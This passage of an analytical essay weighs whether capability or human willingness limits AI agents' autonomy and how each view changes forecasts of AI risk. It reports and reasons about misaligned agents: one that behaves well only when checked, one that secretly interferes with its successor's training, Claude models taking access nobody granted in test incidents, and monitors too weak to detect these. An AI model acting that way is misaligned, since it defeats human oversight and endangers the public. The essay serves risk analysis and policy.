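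The company can collect this evidence while a clerk still reviews every payment and counts the mistakes, but 30,000 reviews at $5 each cost $150,000. If the clerk catches only 80% of errors, the company needs 37,500 clean reviews instead. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, it needs about 220,000. Inattentive supervision is therefore a poor safeguard and a poor way to find out whether an agent still needs supervising.

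### Driving to Safety

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of this problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, that would take 12.5 years.

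This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, demonstrating the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same fleet. (This allows a one-in-five chance that the test would miss the difference.) Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, about two months of driving, would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

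Kalra and Paddock concluded that it might be impossible to establish the cars' safety before the public used them. They recommended other kinds of testing, such as simulation, as well as pilot programs and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

Ten years later, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, very close to RAND's minimum. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, gives independent support in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. But Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to compare deaths alone statistically.

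Regulators let Waymo carry passengers years before anyone could prove from its driving record that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers do. That decision produced most of the evidence that now exists. If regulators had insisted on proof first, the cars would probably still be in testing, and it would be easy to blame the technology for the delay.

Mileage isn't the only evidence, though. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would build an autonomous car without taking many precautions, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence people already have. Suppose tests and simulations make a company 90% sure that its invoice agent errs once in 100,000 tasks, and leave a 10% chance that the real rate is one in 1,000. After 3,000 tasks without an error, the company can be about 99.4% sure of the lower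 rate. Using the rule of three alone, it would need 30,000 error-free tasks just to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. But the 99.4% depends on the initial 90%, and two people who disagree about that starting number can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same record about whether to let the agent work alone.

### One observation, two explanations

Suppose we see an agent working at L4, with a manager approving large payments. The agent may be able to handle L5 but be allowed only L4, or the company may allow L5 and the agent can't handle it. We observe only the lower of the two limits, so we can't work out both. Economists call this an identification problem.

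We may not know what people are willing to allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that users have to choose between tiring permission prompts and an agent they don't control, so their settings may not reflect what they want. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it try another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

To separate the explanations, something has to change one limit and leave the other alone.

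| What changes | What stays the same | If capability is the limit | If willingness is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law | The model and the work | Autonomy is similar everywhere | Autonomy is higher where the law allows more |
| The model | The rules | Agents soon need less help | The work improves, but approvals continue |
| The default setting | The model | Agents fail more, and people step back in | Agents do more alone without failing more |
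| The accuracy people are told | The task | Permission rises with accuracy | Permission hardly changes |

Comparing places with different laws is difficult because the work usually differs too. San Francisco's stricter regulator may have delayed Waymo's launch there, but the city is also harder to drive in. Human drivers there have 3.4 times as many crashes with injuries per mile as those in Phoenix, according to Waymo's figures for the areas it serves. Sedasys allows a better comparison, because it was approved in Europe three years before the US, and the machine and the medical procedures were much the same in both places.

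The effect of capability would be easier to isolate if companies released new models without changing the rules at the same time. Better models gave Anthropic a reason to loosen its controls in August, when it made auto mode the default. It argued that this would make models designed for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, more practical to leave running for hours.

That change could still be informative, because enterprise customers initially had to opt in, while individuals and teams got auto mode by default. If agents' uninterrupted runs grew by 40% on team plans and 10% on enterprise plans, the default would probably explain about 30 points of the growth on team plans. Anthropic's announcement came before the change, so it doesn't include this comparison. Anthropic does report that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, but those users chose it and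 may have been more productive anyway.

Auto mode also changed reliability. The model was the same, but the model and its automated check together were safer as well as more autonomous. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the test where people caught 13.6%.

Experiments can control this better. Biswas and colleagues knew how accurate their simulated AI was, but each task had its own accuracy, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of accuracy from that of the task. In a more direct test, researchers would tell half of a group of finance managers that an agent errs once in 100 payments, tell the other half once in 10,000, and ask each manager to set a spending limit. With the same $5 review, the cost-minimizing limits would be $625 and $62,500. If both groups chose about $500, that would suggest the agent's reliability had little effect on the limits they set.

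Even this might not work if people don't believe what they are told. Wheeler and colleagues asked people to suppose that an AI could do the whole task, yet those who trusted the AI more still wanted it to do more. Some people may have doubted the assumption, while others may have trusted the AI's ability but not its maker's motives. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, separates judgments about whether the agent's work was correct from judgments about whether it should have acted at all. A single rating of trust can hide this difference.

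An organization can also show which of its limits on an agent depend on evidence by writing its rules down in advance. Arora and colleagues describe an agent that helps a hospital discharge patients. To justify using it, the hospital would require it to reduce delays by at least 20% over 90 patient stays. Some actions, such as signing the discharge order, would remain forbidden regardless of its results. Meeting the target for speed wouldn't be enough to justify removing the clinician, because even 90 stays without serious harm would rule out only a rate of harm above one in 30.

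### Two hard cases

A ban can make it hard to tell whether capability or the law limits an agent's autonomy, because it can prevent regulators from learning how reliable the agent is. Suppose a country forbids AI therapy, and an agent would make one serious mistake in a million sessions. Regulators wouldn't know that rate, and to confirm it they would need about three million sessions without such a mistake, which their own ban prevents. Their refusal could be reasonable given the evidence they have, even if they are wrong about the agent. If other countries collected the evidence and the ban remained, we could say with much more confidence that the law was the limit.

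Suppose everyone at a company trusts an agent that gets a tenth of invoices wrong. The lower-of-two-limits model predicts little autonomy, because the agent can't handle more. But the company lets it pay every invoice, and it makes about 30 wrong payments a month. The model fails here because an unreliable agent can keep acting until somebody notices its mistakes, whereas an agent that gets stuck has to ask for help, whatever its owner allows.

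If the agent makes 30 errors a month, somebody will probably notice soon. But if it makes one disastrous payment in 100,000, the company will wait an average of almost 28 years for the first one. Misplaced trust can therefore last longest when errors are rare and very expensive. For the same reason, nobody can quickly show that a good agent deserves more trust.

### Are there really two limits?

The best argument that capability and willingness are distinct limits is that people can change one without changing the other. Feng and colleagues, for example, describe one agent at five levels of autonomy, and they recommend measuring autonomy and capability separately. The two limits affect each other, but so do a person's weight and how far they can run, and a doctor can still measure both. The distinction also matters in practice, because a law can still restrict an agent after its model improves,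 and repealing that law won't stop the agent from paying forged invoices.

People with access to similar AI also disagree about how much autonomy to allow it. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, the type of task and the measured traits explained only about 7% of the variation in the autonomy developers accepted. Adding each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to 49%. The developers did different jobs, so some may have had good reasons to be stricter. But they all worked for one company, and the AI's error rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

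The best argument on the other side is that *C* depends on people's standards as well as on the agent. It is the highest level at which the agent works "reliably enough", and people decide what is enough. A hobbyist may accept one error in ten and a bank only one in 160,000, so the same agent has a high *C* for the hobbyist and a low one for the bank. Willingness is then part of the definition of capability. And when an agent makes mistakes without getting stuck, its unreliability limits its autonomy only if people respond to the mistakes by becoming less willing to let it act.

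We can answer part of this by using the same standard for everyone. If "enough" means the point at which a review causes more loss than it prevents, counting everyone's losses, then *C* depends on the agent and the size of those losses, not on anyone's temperament. We can then call any stricter requirement reluctance and any looser one over-delegation.

Comparing an agent's error rate with what it is allowed to do can separate capability from willingness when errors are common enough to count. A company can learn within two months whether its agent makes fewer than one error in 160 invoices. If it does, and the company still requires approval for small payments years later, willingness is clearly the limit. When the feared error happens once in a million tasks, no single employer can tell from its own records whether its caution is excessive. It is then more useful to ask what evidence the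 person refusing would accept, and whether they will let anyone collect it. A regulator who sets a threshold and permits a supervised trial is waiting for reliability, while one who also refuses the trial is preventing anyone from finding out whether the agent is reliable enough.

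## How does each view change forecasts of AI risk?

An agent that has to wait for approval can do less damage than one that doesn't, so forecasts of AI risk depend on how much autonomy people grant as well as on how capable agents become. The two views lead to quite different forecasts for agents the public uses. The forecasts differ less for agents inside the companies that develop AI, because most of the obstacles to delegation are missing there. Some of the most serious risks also begin inside these companies.

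### Accidents by deployed agents

On the capability view, companies stop reviewing an agent's work once its errors are rare, so an agent should be fairly safe by the time it works alone. The total number of accidents could still rise, because agents will do many more tasks without review. Suppose agents do a million unreviewed tasks a year and make one error in every 1,000 tasks, or 1,000 errors a year. If a new model errs a tenth as often and companies therefore give it 100 times as many unreviewed tasks, it will make 10,000 errors a year.

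More accidents wouldn't prove that anyone had delegated too much. In the earlier example, a $5 review catches 80% of errors, so a company that minimizes its costs drops the review when errors cost less than $6.25 per task on average. At that threshold, ten million unreviewed tasks would lead to $62.5 million in losses. Reviewing them all would also cost $62.5 million, with $50 million spent on reviews and $12.5 million lost to the errors they missed.

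On the willingness view, agents do less by themselves, so they cause fewer accidents. How many fewer depends on how people restrict them. An invoice agent with no access to the bank can't send money to a fraudster. If it has access and a clerk approves its payments as carelessly as Anthropic's testers approved commands, the clerk will stop only about one wrong payment in seven.

Many OpenClaw users connected a week-old agent to their email, which neither view predicts in its simple form. Forecasters who rely on either view will therefore probably expect too few accidents in the next few years, especially among individuals and small companies.

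### Why internal deployment matters most

Most of the obstacles described so far apply when a developer supplies an agent to somebody else. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, avoids nearly all of them. A developer can let an agent run experiments without getting a license or reassuring customers. Few computer workers belong to a union that could object. The staff know the models unusually well, and the company can reorganize its work around them, as Anthropic has. So even if hospitals and factories take decades to adopt AI, AI companies could adopt it in their own research sooner.

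The public may never get to use some of these models. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it didn't plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A regulator who looked only at released products would have missed this model, which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, its most capable public model at the time.

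Outsiders also have little say in how developers use such models. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that one of Anthropic's compliance frameworks has no binding rules on internal deployment, and that Claude already "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the complaint and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and considered the use of Claude ordinary business. In Europe, lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to a developer's own research.

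Under the review formula, a developer might delegate research sooner than a bank delegates payments, because checking every step isn't worth much when a failed experiment may waste only $1,000 of computing time. But if a model secretly interfered with its successor's training, people outside the company could bear most of the harm. A developer that counted only its own losses would then drop its checks too early, even if it estimated the agent's reliability correctly.

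Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls catastrophic harm from misaligned models "unlikely" in external use compared with internal use. Developers have started to let outsiders examine the risk from internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally.

### AI that speeds up AI research

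If AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, progress could accelerate very quickly. In October, METR examined whether this had begun at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used those estimates to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

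All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly when a company would rather have only AIs as researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' methods give different dates for the first milestone. Their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in "research taste" (judgment about which research to do) gives July or September. Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028, but Lifland and colleagues warn that people may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

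These forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so in effect they apply the capability view to AI companies. The definition of the milestone allows for a little more reluctance, because it depends on what a company would prefer if it had to choose. A company could therefore reach the milestone and still keep all its researchers.

One of the methods extends the trend in how much of Anthropic's research and development is automated, which depends on both what the agents can do and what the company lets them do. The agents are closer to the milestone than this trend suggests if Anthropic is holding them back, and further away if it is delegating too much.

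Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 making decisions and 80 doing work that agents could do. If agents do that work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If they do it 100 times as fast, the project takes just under 21 days. The project can't go more than five times as fast while people spend 20 days on decisions, however good the agents become. If the company cuts those 20 days to five, the project takes about six days with the faster agents.

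So a company that insists on human decisions can prevent the most extreme acceleration, but it can't prevent a large one. In the example, the company could still do almost five years of research in one year, unless it ran short of computing power. METR (2026) made a related criticism in May, when it found that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research had left out the possibility that research could speed up without being fully automated.

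There is also evidence that agents' judgment still limits them. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. Google, as described earlier, found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole.

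METR's later evidence from Anthropic is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The forecasts for 2027 therefore depend heavily on a rough estimate for one company, although simple extrapolations that don't use that estimate directly give similar dates.

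### Loss of control to misaligned systems

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users didn't intend. People lose control of it if they can no longer correct it or switch it off.

An employer who follows the capability view gives an agent more freedom as its record improves. That works for ordinary mistakes, but a misaligned agent might behave well while people check its work. The rule of three holds only if unreviewed payments are like reviewed ones, so a long record without errors offers no protection against an agent that can tell which payments will be reviewed.

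The willingness view is somewhat reassuring, because an agent without access to money, weapons or other computers has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. But this protection is weakest inside AI companies, where agents may work on the code and training of their successors. A capable enough agent might also take access that nobody gave it, as Claude models did in the four test incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

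Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in February. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. But if one did, Anthropic considers itself only "somewhat likely" to avert a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the risk report for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples the company withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence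 suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing.

If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that reason will cease to hold as models improve. Anthropic would then have to show that its models are aligned, or rely on limits on what it lets them do. METR had much better access to the company's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

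According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and has called for a pause.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss.

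By "speculative" they don't simply mean improbable. They contrast two kinds of probability:

- In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter.
- If an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance in the next decade, more observations probably won't settle the matter, because the outcome depends on events that nobody can foresee.

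Narayanan and Kapoor put misalignment in the first group because the true risk might be zero and research might show that it is. They therefore want governments to make reducing this uncertainty a major goal and to prepare society to withstand many kinds of harm, rather than concentrate on superintelligent AI. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

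*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI risk is more like nuclear war than the asteroid. That seems right for AI in general, since the outcome depends on what developers and governments choose to do. It is less clear for a particular model, which either has dangerous goals or doesn't. Even then, the asteroid comparison is reassuring only if someone can find out in time whether the model has such goals, and METR doubts that Anthropic's current methods can do this.

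Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AI will run hospitals or power grids by 2028, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI company will let AI do most of its research by then. If the AI Futures Project is right about research and Narayanan and Kapoor are right about everywhere else, most people's workplaces could look fairly normal while the risk inside a few companies rose quickly.

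### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose influence without any system disobeying them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that as governments and companies come to depend less on human work, they will give less attention to people.

On the capability view, agents could replace people fairly quickly once the agents are cheaper and better at most jobs. The willingness view implies a slower change, because laws, contracts and habits would keep people in many positions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, which would leave them with important work.

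But people can keep their positions and lose the influence that came with them. Suppose a bank's loan officers approve every application an agent recommends and reject every one it advises against. The bank could truthfully tell a regulator that a person makes every decision, yet the loans would be the same without the officers. In Anthropic's trial, analysts usually chose the option their agent favored, which suggests that this could happen even when people believe they are using their own judgment.

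A forecaster who tracked only agents' official autonomy could therefore miss much of this change. The willingness view would still be right about what companies formally permit, but those permissions would be weak evidence of who was making the decisions.

### A developer that chose to wait

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

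The delay postpones a more capable model, while the 14-day wait applies to a model that already exists but may not yet be used. The wait is therefore a small but clear example of the willingness view inside an AI company.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much each would slow progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
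|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

According to the same modeling, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, largely because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty. Those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

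Making researchers wait even briefly to use a new model can matter because models improve so often. If a developer finishes a better model every 60 days, a 14-day wait means that its researchers use the previous model for nearly a quarter of the time. With a 60-day wait, they are always one model behind.

Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would bind Anthropic's competitors too. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would probably take many more years than the US lead over China allows.

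Anthropic's restraint is evidence against the strong claim that competition prevents any developer from holding back. Amodei notes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. But the company chose both measures itself and can drop the 14-day wait at any time. For now, its restraint is better evidence that a developer can limit its agents than that developers in general will.

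### When permission catches up suddenly

If the willingness view is right, agents' abilities could get far ahead of what people let them do. Suppose agents can reliably handle tasks that take a person an hour, and people let them do tasks of that length on their own. If the task length agents can handle then doubles every six months, while the length people allow doubles every 18 months, after three years agents could handle 64-hour tasks but would be allowed to do only four-hour tasks on their own.

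| | Agents can handle | People allow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour | None |
| After 1 year | 4 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.5-fold |
| After 2 years | 16 hours | 2.5 hours | 6.3-fold |
| After 3 years | 64 hours | 4 hours | 16-fold |

If people then lifted their restrictions, agents would immediately go from four-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks, a change that would have taken another six years at the old pace.

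Agents' autonomy can increase suddenly when people decide to allow more of it, as happened when Anthropic made automated approval the default. A recession could lead many employers to drop human approvals in the same month to cut costs, or a company could drop them because its main competitor had.

The agents in the example can handle 64-hour tasks, so the sudden change wouldn't simply be over-delegation. The danger comes from faults the tests missed. If companies moved to longer tasks gradually, a fault that appears only in tasks longer than eight hours would first harm the few companies that had reached that length, and others could learn from it. After a sudden increase, thousands of companies could discover the same fault in the same week, before any of them had practice dealing with it.

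Three years of slow delegation would give people time to prepare. Insurers could collect records, and developers could improve their monitoring. The EU's postponed rules on high-risk AI could take effect before most of the agents they cover worked alone. Agents given more freedom after the delay would also make fewer mistakes than agents given it three years earlier.

This time is more useful if agents spend it doing long tasks under supervision, because somebody can then count the agents' mistakes, and a company can later relax its rules in stages, as Utah plans to do with prescriptions. Going from four-hour tasks to 64-hour ones takes only four doublings, so even a company that waited three months after each doubling would finish within a year. If people keep agents away from long tasks altogether, they will know little more at the end of the three years than at the start.

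For accidents, slow delegation is probably worth the risk of a sudden catch-up if people use the time to gather evidence. It helps much less with loss of control. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would arrive around the end of the first year in the table, when the public would still be limiting agents to tasks of about an hour and a half. Slow public adoption could make the danger inside AI companies harder to notice, because voters and legislators would see few accidents and might conclude that agents were still weak.

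The example also makes the gap look more certain than it is. If people allow agents more autonomy as they see fewer errors, the two rates can't stay so far apart for long. Among OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters, most of a similar gap closed within months.

### What to measure

Each view suggests different measurements, because each locates the main limit in a different place.

| Risk | If capability is the limit | If willingness is the limit |
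|---|---|---|
| Accidents | How often agents make serious errors in ordinary work | How many tasks agents do without review, and how many planted errors reviewers catch |
| Faster AI research | How well agents choose experiments and interpret results | Which research decisions developers leave to agents, and how long people take over the rest |
| Loss of control | Whether agents can deceive monitors or break into other systems | What agents inside AI companies can access, and who can stop them |
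| Loss of influence | Which jobs agents do better without human help | How often people change an agent's recommendation, and whether they could still do the work without it |

Several measurements in the middle column are difficult. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

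Forecasters have also had trouble choosing what to measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they had based their forecasts of automated coding on METR's time horizons, but couldn't tell what horizon would let a company do without human programmers. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds programmers up. That measure is closer to what they want to predict, but it also depends on how much the company lets its agents do and how quickly people answer them.

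The measurements in the right-hand column are mostly easier to make, since companies already have records of permissions, approvals and access. The problem is getting companies to share them. Amodei wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Lifland supports this. The evaluators could still be unable to publish their findings, as METR's experience shows, so a regulator would need the right to see the redacted parts.

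Regulators could also ask each developer for three dates for every major model: when training finished, when staff began using it for AI research, and when the public got access. The time between the second and third dates would show how long staff had used the model for research before the public could use it, though neither view predicts the dates precisely. For a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release, the third date would stay blank.
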